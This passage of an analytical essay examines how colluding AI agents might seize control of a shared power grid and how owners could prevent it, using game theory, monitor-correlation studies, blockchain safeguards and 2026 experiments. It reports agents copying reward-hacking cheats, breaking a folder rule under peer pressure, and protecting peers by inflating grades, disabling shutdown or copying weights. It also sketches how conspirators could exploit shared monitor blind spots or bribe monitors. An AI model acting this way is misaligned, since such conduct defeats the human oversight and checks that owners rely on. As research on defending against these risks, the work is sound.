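| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
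| Two patient, only one sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Most of this supports Drexler. Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, and five agents never settled on a common price. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm kept prices within 2 to 8 percent of the competitive level. But three agents raised prices more than two did, and a difference in model size had little effect because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A company therefore can't rely on mixing large and small versions of a model to prevent collusion.

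Limiting what the agents can see would make it harder for them to conspire, but also harder to monitor each other. The best compromise on the grid may be to show every agent a live record of who holds which keys and little else. Agents need that record to stop a takeover. Showing them each other's plans or earnings isn't necessary for that, and would help conspirators check that everyone was keeping to a secret bargain.

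### Trust on the last move

Members of a price-fixing ring can punish a betrayal later, but after the last step of a conspiracy to seize the grid, the victims of a betrayal may have no way to respond. Suppose two agents gather keys together and one of them will hold the final set. If that agent keeps everything, its payoff is 3.2 instead of the 1.6 it would get by sharing, and its partner gets nothing. A partner that foresees this won't hand over its own keys, so the plot may collapse before it starts. Even if the takeover were certain to succeed, an agent that intended to keep the bargain should join only if it put the chance of betrayal below about 11 percent.

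An attacker that promises a monitor a share of control in return for its silence has the same problem. By Gan's formula, the share would have to be about 26 percent to match what the monitor gets by keeping the rule. The attacker could give up that much and still be left with 2.38. But it would hand over the share only after the takeover, when nobody could force it to keep its promise.

So an irreversible prize makes conspirators' promises as hard to enforce as their victims' threats. This gives victims only limited protection, because a conspirator may not need to trust its partner. If two evenly matched agents expect a final struggle for the whole grid, each has an even chance of winning 3.2, which is still worth 1.6 on average. Assuming the takeover succeeds and the struggle does no damage, an agent would join if it thought it had at least a 44 percent chance of winning the struggle.

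Conspirators could also make it impossible for either to betray the other. If every command to the captured grid required both agents' keys, the takeover would be permanent for the victims, but the two agents would still be in a repeated game with each other. *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that AIs might instead build a successor that combines their goals and hand everything over to it. The paper acknowledges that each AI might try to rig the successor in its own favor, and suggests cryptography as a possible way to guarantee the successor's goals.

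The essay also argues that AIs which reason alike wouldn't plan a betrayal, because each would know that the others had reached the same plan. The alliance would then fail, and all of them would be worse off. This argument is most convincing for copies of one model, whose choices are likely to match. Another reader in the 2022 discussion worried that copies would have no reason to defect against each other, and Drexler accepted that for some purposes designers must treat several copies as one source of information. If four of the grid's five agents run on the same model, the owners should perhaps plan as though they had two agents.

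Even when colluding agents stop trusting each other, it may happen too late to help their owners, because an alliance that falls apart the day after a takeover has already done the damage.

### When monitors miss the same things

Honest monitors can fail together too. If five monitors each catch half of all violations independently, all five miss only 3 percent, since 0.5 to the power 5 is 0.031. If instead 30 percent of violations fall into a blind spot that all five share, and each monitor independently catches half of the rest, together they miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.031, or 32 percent. Adding monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 30 percent.

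Catching the other 68 percent would deter an attacker that didn't know where the blind spot was, but one that knew would use it every time and never be caught. An agent that runs on the same model as its monitors may be well placed to predict what they will miss.

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly with test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that upgrading every monitor could make their errors more alike.

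Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and adding similar judges could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

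Other tests also suggest that AI models share blind spots. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about 3.5 judges' worth of independent evidence. In a small exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models got the same 6 of 46 questions wrong. None of these studies had models watch for a takeover, so the overlap on the grid could be quite different.

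Shared errors do less harm if one correct monitor is enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and a majority vote among them was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. The answers alone don't show which model to believe on a legal question, whereas on the grid, an alarm about stolen keys gives the other agents something specific to check.

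If any single alarm triggered a response, the monitors would catch more defections than if they voted. But five monitors could also raise up to five times as many false alarms as one, so this rule suits only responses that are easy to undo.

Owners can also add a monitor that works differently, like the 20-line program that outperformed nine language models at spotting a leak. That program only counts keys, so it can't share a language model's misconceptions.

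### Tools from the fight against cartels

Governments have long experience of breaking up conspiracies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), which proposed the whistleblower agents, sorts their methods into five groups and suggests a version of each for AI agents. The last column of the table applies them to a takeover.

| Method | Human example | Version for AI agents | When it can stop a takeover |
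|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Lower rewards, fewer permissions, exclusion | Only by deterring agents that expect to fail |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck cartel | Immunity for the first to report, bounties | If the report comes in time |
| Monitoring and audits | Regulators screen electricity bids for odd patterns | Activity logs, overseer agents, random audits | If detection comes in time |
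| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member cheat unseen | Restricted messages, varied models, changing partners | Before it starts |
| Governance | Agencies rotate their staff | Rotating overseers, gradual rollout, human shutdown | Before it starts or while it is under way |

Sanctions work only by punishing agents after the fact. Idowu and colleagues note that AI agents may escape even ordinary sanctions, because an owner can erase an agent's record by copying, restarting or slightly altering it. They also describe a simulation in which simple pricing agents lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. But those agents learned from many rounds of penalties, and after a successful takeover there would be no later round to learn from.

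Leniency programs start a race to confess, in which the first cartel member to report goes free and the others are punished. Immunity also depends on later punishment, so it is worth nothing to a conspirator that expects the takeover to succeed. A bounty avoids this weakness because the owners can pay it while they still control the grid. Each member of a pair gains 0.18 by conspiring. If an agent that reported the plot could return to normal cooperation with a bounty of 0.2, it would get 1.62, more than its half of a certain success. Each conspirator would also know that its partner had this option. The bounty would have to exceed 1.78 to tempt an agent that was certain it could betray its partner and keep everything.

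The timing of a report matters as much as the size of the reward. Idowu and colleagues propose larger rewards for earlier reports, and on the grid the owners could withhold the reward for any report that arrives after the seven-hour response window closes.

Bounties might lead agents to invent accusations against competitors, or to take turns colluding and confessing to collect the money. Conspirators might also retaliate against an informer in later dealings. Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme for pricing agents in which the platform compensates the first agent to break a pact if the others punish it by cutting their prices. If the scheme works, the platform never has to pay, because the offer alone breaks the pact.

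Agents can fall into a harmful pattern without anything that resembles knowledge of a plot, so they may have nothing to confess. Models with the same training may also act alike without coordinating. Auditors then have to infer collusion from the agents' actions, messages or internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) combined readings of several models' internal activity. This worked well when researchers had instructed the agents to collude, but only partly when collusion emerged by itself.

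Market design depends least on later punishment, because it makes a conspiracy harder to form. But it can interfere with the other methods. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents with restricted communication may find it harder to report a plot, and on the grid they would also find it harder to agree on a response. Giving each agent a private channel to the owners, while keeping its messages to the other agents short and open to inspection, could reduce this conflict.

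## Rules that stop the act before it is complete

Rewards for informers and limits on messages make a takeover harder to plan but no harder to carry out. If punishment would come too late, the grid's designers should also ensure that no agent can complete the unrecoverable act alone or quickly. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem depends on much the same condition, that no single player can make the game irreversible. Designers can get closer to this condition by requiring several agents' consent, delaying dangerous actions, dividing them into small steps, or letting agents read each other's commitments in advance. All four methods also slow down or expose honest agents.

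### Requiring several agents

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies systems in which agents decide one after another and some sequences of decisions end in harm. The paper calls an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the sequence, it could have guaranteed safety whatever the others did. A system has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

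Their example has three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. Factory 1 chooses between lakes A and B, then factory 2 between B and C, then factory 3 between A and C. If the first two choose A and B, factory 3 can save all the fish by choosing C, so it is responsible if it chooses A. If the first two choose A and C, some fish will die whatever factory 3 does. Nobody is responsible in that case, because neither of the first two could have guaranteed a safe result alone. If one company controls factories 2 and 3, this gap in responsibility closes, but no division of control in this example gives two-oversight.

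Two-oversight becomes possible with six factories if four of them can reach each lake and four loads kill the fish. Suppose three AI agents each decide for one of the first three factories and one of the last three. After three loads, no lake has more than two. If one lake has two, only two of the remaining factories can reach it, and the fish die only if both use it. Different agents control those two factories, so either agent can prevent the harm.

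If only one agent is rogue, at least one of the two responsible agents is honest and can stop it. Likewise, (k + 1)-oversight protects against k colluding agents, because at least one of the k + 1 is not colluding.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control gives k-oversight, then a division among only k agents does too. With six factories, for example, one agent can run the first three and another the last three. Either agent can guarantee safety by putting one load in each lake, because the other can then add at most two loads to any lake.

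The proof gives each position a number, roughly how many wrong decisions separate it from unavoidable harm. One decision can lower the number by at most 1, and every position offers at least one choice that doesn't lower it. Agent 1 makes the decisions at positions numbered 1, agent 2 at positions numbered 2, and so on up to k. If the process starts at k or higher, it can reach zero only if each of the k agents makes a wrong decision. If it starts below k, no way of dividing control among the agents gives k-oversight. A computer can calculate the numbers efficiently, so designers could check a system before building it.

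On the grid, new keys might take effect only after three agents had approved them in turn. This three-oversight would protect against two agents conspiring. But if all three approvers ran on the same model, one trick might fool them all.

The guarantee concerns what honest agents could do, and an agent that misreads a request still counts as responsible. The guarantee also assumes that the agents can see every decision and that the designers have listed every possible move. The model would not cover a thief that got new keys by deceiving an engineer.

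In April 2026, thieves took about $290 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project that relied on one verifier to approve transfers between blockchains. LayerZero blames that setup in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), but it ran the verifier and so has an interest in that explanation. It says the attackers tampered with the systems that supplied the verifier's data. The security company OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two independent verifiers, though the default was one. A second verifier that used the same data might also have approved the theft.

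### What a veto costs

The factory model includes only harm, so it leaves out the loss when a useful action never happens. Suppose an agent on the grid needs its peers' approval to change any keys. Each of the four peers wrongly approves 10 percent of improper requests and is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Approvals required | Improper requests that pass | Proper requests blocked |
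|---|---|---|
| One named peer | 10% | 5% |
| Two named peers | 1% | 9.8% |
| All four peers | 0.01% | 18.5% |
| Any two of the four | 5.2% | 0.05% |
| Any three of the four | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Requiring approval from any three of the four peers is better on both counts than requiring it from two named peers. But it doesn't give k-oversight, because the other three might approve a request that one peer refuses. Mohsen and Naumov make this point with three agents who all vote to kill a cat when two votes are enough, so none of them could have saved it alone. With a veto, one attentive honest agent is enough to prevent harm, whereas under the three-of-four rule two peers have to refuse. If the same requests fooled all four peers, 10 percent of improper requests would pass under every rule in the table.

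An agent with a veto can also use it to bargain. It could refuse to approve a competitor's repairs until it received a larger share of the grid's income. A worse problem is that a thief could block the new keys that its peers issue to stop a theft, if issuing them needed the consent of all five agents.

Stopping a change should therefore be easier than making one. For example, any one agent could freeze a pending change for an hour, but completing it would take three approvals. The freeze would have to expire, or an agent could hold up a competitor indefinitely. Even then, if each of the four peers mistakenly froze 1 percent of proper requests, about 4 percent of proper requests would be late.

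### Delays with a right to object

Some blockchains make irreversible actions wait so that others can object. An optimistic rollup processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and regularly posts a summary of the results there. Ethereum releases money based on the summary without checking it, but only after a challenge period in which others can prove it false. According to documentation from Arbitrum, a large rollup, a summary is confirmed if no challenge succeeds by the end of the period. A false summary that nobody challenges could therefore let a thief withdraw other people's money for good.

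The period has usually been seven days. L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups, explains in its *Stage 1 update* that most of this time is there in case a majority of the computers that run Ethereum block every objection, not for finding the error. Users would need about six days to detect such an attack and move to a version of the network without the attackers. The seventh day is for honest challengers to prove their case.

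L2BEAT has since lowered the minimum to five days for rollups in its middle category, which don't have to withstand such a majority. One of the five days covers bribery. If a challenger offers a fee of about $14 million, an attacker has to outbid it in each of the day's roughly 7,200 blocks, which would cost about $100 billion in total. The other four days cover network failures. That is eight times a proposed 12-hour limit, which was based on the worst network failure Ethereum has experienced. L2BEAT also reports that Arbitrum One had been using a period of 6 days and 8 hours, below the old minimum, because its settings were based on the wrong time between blocks.

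A similar delay would greatly reduce the monitoring the grid needs. When a takeover took 12 minutes and the response took two, the agents had to audit each other 144 times a day. If new keys took effect only after 24 hours, and the old ones worked until then, one audit a day would be enough. With two audits a day, even owners who needed 12 hours to respond in person would have enough time. An agent that received an ambiguous alarm would also have time to check again, and less reason to strike first.

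The delay has to last longer than any attempt to silence objectors, and it has to be enforced by something the thief can't alter. Somebody also has to object, which can be expensive. Base, a rollup associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, used a challenge system in which a dispute could take dozens of steps. Base says the deposits meant to deter false claims could reach hundreds of ETH, Ethereum's currency, in a full-length dispute, and that this strained honest defenders. According to Base's *Proof System*, a false summary could stand if challengers couldn't afford to dispute every false summary.

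Base has since stopped accepting summaries just because nobody challenges them. Every summary now needs a proof in advance, either from isolated hardware or from a mathematical method that doesn't rely on trusted hardware. Anyone can still challenge a false summary, and if two proofs contradict each other, the system disables the prover at fault. A summary with both kinds of proof waits one day, but this route is rarely used because the mathematical proof is expensive. With a single proof, the wait was seven days until June 2026, when Base cut it to five. Base (2026) explains that it made the cut because the wait now mainly allows time to find and disable a faulty prover.

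For an unrecoverable act on the grid, silence should count as refusal. Each of the four peers might leave it to the others to object. If the act required their approval, their silence would block the takeover instead of letting it through, but it would also block honest requests that nobody had read.

### Skipping the delay in an emergency

A storm could force the agents to change keys within minutes, so a strict 24-hour wait might itself damage the grid. But an attacker could also use any emergency exception whose conditions it could meet.

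Arbitrum has a Security Council of 12 people for this purpose. According to a proposal to the Arbitrum DAO, its governing body, nine members can change the system's software immediately, and seven can change it after delays totaling 13 days. It therefore takes four members to block an immediate change and six to block a delayed one.

The council used its emergency power three days after the KelpDAO theft, freezing about 30,766 ETH that the thief held on Arbitrum One, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). A 13-day delay would have given the thief plenty of time to move the money. To freeze the money, the council briefly installed software that could impersonate an account holder, transferred the money, and restored the original software. Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's governing body.

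Most comments on the announcement approved of the result, but several people worried about the method. One pointed out that the council could use the same power against any account, and another noted that it had published no criteria for using it. L2BEAT had cited such powers as a reason to accept a shorter challenge period in its middle category, since a council that can change the software instantly is a more likely threat than an attack by most of the network. A longer delay adds little protection if an attacker would find it easier to corrupt the people who can skip it.

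If any four of the grid's five agents could skip the delay, the other four could lock out a lone thief at once. But two colluding agents could block them, and four colluding agents could take over the grid immediately. It would be safer to let agents skip the delay only for actions that others can undo, such as a temporary freeze. The owners would still have to decide on repairs that could neither wait nor be undone, and some of those repairs would come too late.

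### Moving in small steps

Two parties can also limit their possible losses by trusting each other with only a little at a time. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* describes two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second may be tempted to cheat. If they divide the payments into a hundred parts, each risks only $10,000 at a time and can stop as soon as the other does.

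In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) model a game in which cooperation, rather than defection, is irreversible. In each period, two players choose a level of cooperation that they can later raise but never lower. Each benefits from the other's cooperation but is made worse off by its own. Irreversibility helps because neither player can take back its cooperation, but it also prevents them from punishing each other by cooperating less. A player can punish the other only by refusing to raise its own level further.

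The players therefore can't cooperate fully at once, because neither would have anything left to withhold. They also can't agree on a last increase, because neither would have a reason to make it. In one example, each player gains 1 for every unit of the other's cooperation and loses half the square of its own level, so they do best together when both cooperate at level 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then 0.56, and approaches 0.8 without ever reaching it. After ten periods it is at 0.69.

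Cooperation stops rising at 0.8 because a player gains from raising its own level only through the other player's next increase. At level c, a small increase lowers that player's payoff by about c per unit. The other player's increase adds 1 per unit but comes a period later, so it is worth only the discount factor, δ, which is 0.8 here. Once c exceeds δ, a player does better to stop. More patient players get closer to full cooperation. Stopping short loses little in this example, since each player gets 0.48 per period at a level of 0.8 and 0.5 at a level of 1.

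The result depends on how the benefits grow as cooperation increases. If they rise in a straight line up to full cooperation, sufficiently patient players approach that level, while less patient ones don't cooperate at all. If a large part of the benefit comes only on completion, the players never receive that part, however patient they are. In Lockwood and Thomas's example, very patient players get an average payoff of about 0.5, when full cooperation would give them 1.5.

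Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. The grid agents could disarm in the same way. Suppose each agent starts with emergency access to its neighbors' systems and gives it up piece by piece, by destroying passwords that nobody can recreate. An agent can cheat only by stopping early, which leaves it with slightly more access than the others. But if the process ends at 0.8, every agent still has a fifth of the access it was meant to give up. If that is enough for a takeover, the main danger remains.

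The model is less helpful when the harm can't be reversed. A betrayed player loses one small step and can then stop, whereas the victims of a takeover lose everything at the last step, however small it is. Dividing the act gives them more chances to respond, but it also lets an attacker make each step seem too minor to justify open conflict. The peers would have to stop and check well before the point of no return, and the earlier steps would have to be reversible until then. If a transfer of control had ten stages with a 24-hour wait at each, even an honest transfer would take ten days.

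### Commitments that others can read

Small steps work only if the players can withhold something later. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how two players could cooperate even if they meet only once. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise.

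With Gan's payoffs, each player gets 2.5. If one player submits any other program, the two programs no longer match, so the opponent defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1.0. Because the punishment comes in the same move as the deviation, it doesn't depend on later rounds. Tennenholtz extends the method to any number of players and proves that it can sustain the same payoffs as the basic folk theorem without repeating the game.

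A program that cooperates only with an exact match would defect against a cooperative program that differed by one extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such arrangements "very brittle". A program can instead simulate its opponent and respond to what it does, so that opponents that behave alike get the same treatment. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

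This probability is a problem if one successful defection can't be undone. At 5 percent, an agent that always defects gets 1.11 on average, far below the 2.5 for cooperating, but an agent that defected anyway would still succeed one time in twenty. Lowering the probability to 0.1 percent would reduce that risk, but two such programs would then go through 1,000 nested simulations on average instead of 20. That takes little compute for short programs but could take a great deal for large AI models.

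AI models also lack the readable text that Tennenholtz's method requires. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can reliably tell from them what it will do when it has a chance to take over the grid. Two agents could compare digital fingerprints of their weights, but a match would prove only that they were the same model. It wouldn't show that the model cooperates with its copies, and the copies might behave differently if their owners gave them different instructions.

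Running a copy of the neighbor's model is more promising but still unreliable. The model's owner would have to hand over the copy and everything the neighbor had read. As with the drills for monitors, the copy might recognize the test, and a few hundred runs would probably miss a rare defection. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) treats full transparency of this kind as an ideal "inaccessible to current systems".

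Openness can also be dangerous. In an example that Di Giovanni and Clifton adapt, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable. The country keeps them out, and the war happens. As a remedy, Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals private information only to programs committed to doing the same and to keeping the agreement. This again requires commitments that the other side can check.

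The grid's designers could avoid relying on the agents' intentions by having a short program that everyone can read control the keys, and change them only after three approvals and a 24-hour wait. An agent could then request any change but couldn't make it alone. The program protects only what it controls, so it wouldn't stop an agent from physically damaging the grid. Anyone who can replace the program can also remove these requirements, as Arbitrum's council briefly did when it froze the stolen money. Changes to the program therefore need at least as many approvals, and as long a wait, as changes to the keys.

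The owners should also decide which programs the lock will run. Otherwise two conspirators could install a program that automatically divided control between them, so neither would have to trust the other with the last set of keys.

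## What experiments with AI agents have found

The calculations so far assume that agents weigh gains against risks and respond sensibly to what they see of each other. In 2026, several researchers tested parts of this assumption by putting language models into games and shared tasks. Most of these experiments involve violations that others could correct, so they are better evidence of how agents treat each other day to day than of what an agent would do with one chance to take over the grid.

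### Four ways to get agents to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that might lead selfish agents to cooperate. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player is tempted to cheat. In the public goods game, for example, three players each decide whether to pay into a shared pot. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

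The table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game, played once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, full history | New partner each round, with its record and its past partners' records | 0.23 | – |
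| Reputation, simple history | New partner each round, with its own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | Same partner each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation, but universal defection remains possible under each. Contracts and mediation did best because the players settled the terms before anyone acted. Each player proposed a contract or a mediator and the group voted, so one good proposal was enough. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for each player whatever the others did, so players that accepted one did not need to predict the others' behavior. Mediation came second mainly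 because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to hand their decision to the mediator the group had chosen.

Repeated play sustained cooperation fairly well when partners stayed the same. When partners changed every round, cooperation fell sharply, even though the agents could read each new partner's record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If the partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. A good record therefore did little to win an agent cooperation, and one defection could set off several more.

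When further rounds were less likely, these models cooperated slightly more if their partners changed and no differently if their partners stayed the same. In theory, they should have cooperated less. Some of the models in the earlier tournaments also didn't respond to the chance of future rounds as the theory predicts.

Contracts succeeded in Tewolde and colleagues' games, where the payments always went through, but this is weaker evidence for the grid, where an agent that held every key could refuse to pay. Mediation would work better against a takeover if the mediator controlled the keys, like the program that requires three approvals and a 24-hour wait.

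### Reports about agents that never meet again

An agent may behave well toward a stranger if it expects the stranger to tell others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with a donation game. In each round, one agent can give up some of its payoff so that another agent gains a larger amount. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor.

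If only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did, defection in every round is the only equilibrium, however patient the agents are. A donor that gives nothing saves the cost of giving, and its later partners can't tell. Cooperation becomes possible if everyone learns what donors do, either directly or through honest reports from recipients, and the discount factor is at least the cost divided by the benefit. For example, if giving costs 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, the threshold is 0.2.

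Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight models and a discount factor of 0.99. In one version, recipients publicly described how donors had treated them, in tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

| Model | Cooperation without reports | Cooperation with reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
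| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Six of the eight models never cooperated without reports, as the theory predicts. When the agents knew in advance how long the game would last, the reasoning models mostly defected even with reports.

Reporting also kept working under some kinds of abuse. When one agent always defected and never reported anything, the others gradually stopped helping it. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other, and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents compared the reports with their own experience and so still earned more than these two.

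Reports worked much better here than reputation did in *CoopEval*, perhaps because they included a judgment as well as a record. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written reports with a 0 or 1, without explaining which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Each of their groups also seems to have run on a single model, whereas *CoopEval* mixed models. The reported scores also imply that the games were short, with only four chances for each agent to give.

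In every version, the only punishment was that others later refused to help the defector, which would not matter to an agent that had taken over the grid.

People seem to cope better with poor information. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), three groups of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One group saw past actions exactly, one saw a noisy public signal, and one saw a noisy private signal. All three kept cooperating. With noisy signals, people used more complex strategies and were more lenient, which reduced the harm from the noise. This is consistent with the result for private conduct in the donation game, because a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma faces the consequences of its own actions, while a donor never meets the same recipient again. On the grid, though, leniency toward a neighbor that had begun to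 copy keys could use up the seven-hour window.

### Copying a peer that cheats

Agents that watch each other also see each other's violations, and may learn from them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote its program to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

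When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when this record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

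Many agents still cheated after seeing another agent's cheat rejected. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed other agents a way to pass it.

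The effect also carried over to a second problem, where agents cheated 70 percent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent of the time if they had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and no code was labeled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

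Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted or rejected the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record already showed it as accepted. In teams where the record carried no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one agent objected, and 2 when two did. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them.

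The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the experiments used programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

Cheating on a test doesn't harm the agents that see it, so they had little reason to oppose it, whereas a neighbor stealing keys would threaten them directly. The result still suggests a risk after a failed takeover. If the four peers stop the thief and record how it got three sets of keys, they also give each other a plan, and the next thief might avoid the first one's mistake.

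A smaller experiment suggests that agents follow their peers' example more readily than their arguments. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a test at the security company Check Point in which an agent needed a file from a forbidden folder to finish a report. Ten scripted teammates posted messages on a shared board. When they argued for opening the folder, violations fell from 33 percent to between 9 and 17 percent. Violations rose with the number of teammates that first promised to obey the rule and then announced that they had changed their minds, from 44 percent with none to 98 percent with eight.

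The agent broke the rule more than 400 times and never gave a teammate's behavior as its reason. Peers that relied on an agent's own explanations would have missed what influenced it. The test used one model, which Laurmaa doesn't name. The researchers had adjusted the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time.

### Reporting a peer or protecting it

Mutual monitoring also requires agents to act against a peer when they find something wrong. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In some, the model had to grade the other agent's work, which was bad enough to fail. In others, it had to clear a server that held the other agent's weights.

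All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, at rates that reached 99 percent in some cases. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights to another server. Some behaved honestly only when they believed people were watching. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer. The models had only read about their past dealings with the peer.

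*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This suggests that the models weren't specifically favoring other AIs. They may have been reluctant to seriously harm somebody they had worked with.

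In both studies, the peer had performed badly but posed no threat to the model judging it. An agent whose own keys were being stolen might be much less lenient. Models also protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, which is more worrying for the grid because neighbors might be slower to report an agent that had been helpful for months.

Vaid mentions a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents told the rest of their group about a cheat but had no tools to stop it from spreading. In real incidents during 2026, groups of agents coordinated against their developers' intentions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent in these incidents had tried to report or stop the others.

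### Crises in which one act can end the game

Two experiments come closer to the grid problem because they include an irreversible act. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which each agent chooses in every period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. The payoffs have the same order as Gan's, T > C > R > S, but the models saw only the ranking, without numbers. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times.

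| Version | Games that ended in an attack | One attacker | Two or more attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 (65%) | 25 | 27 |
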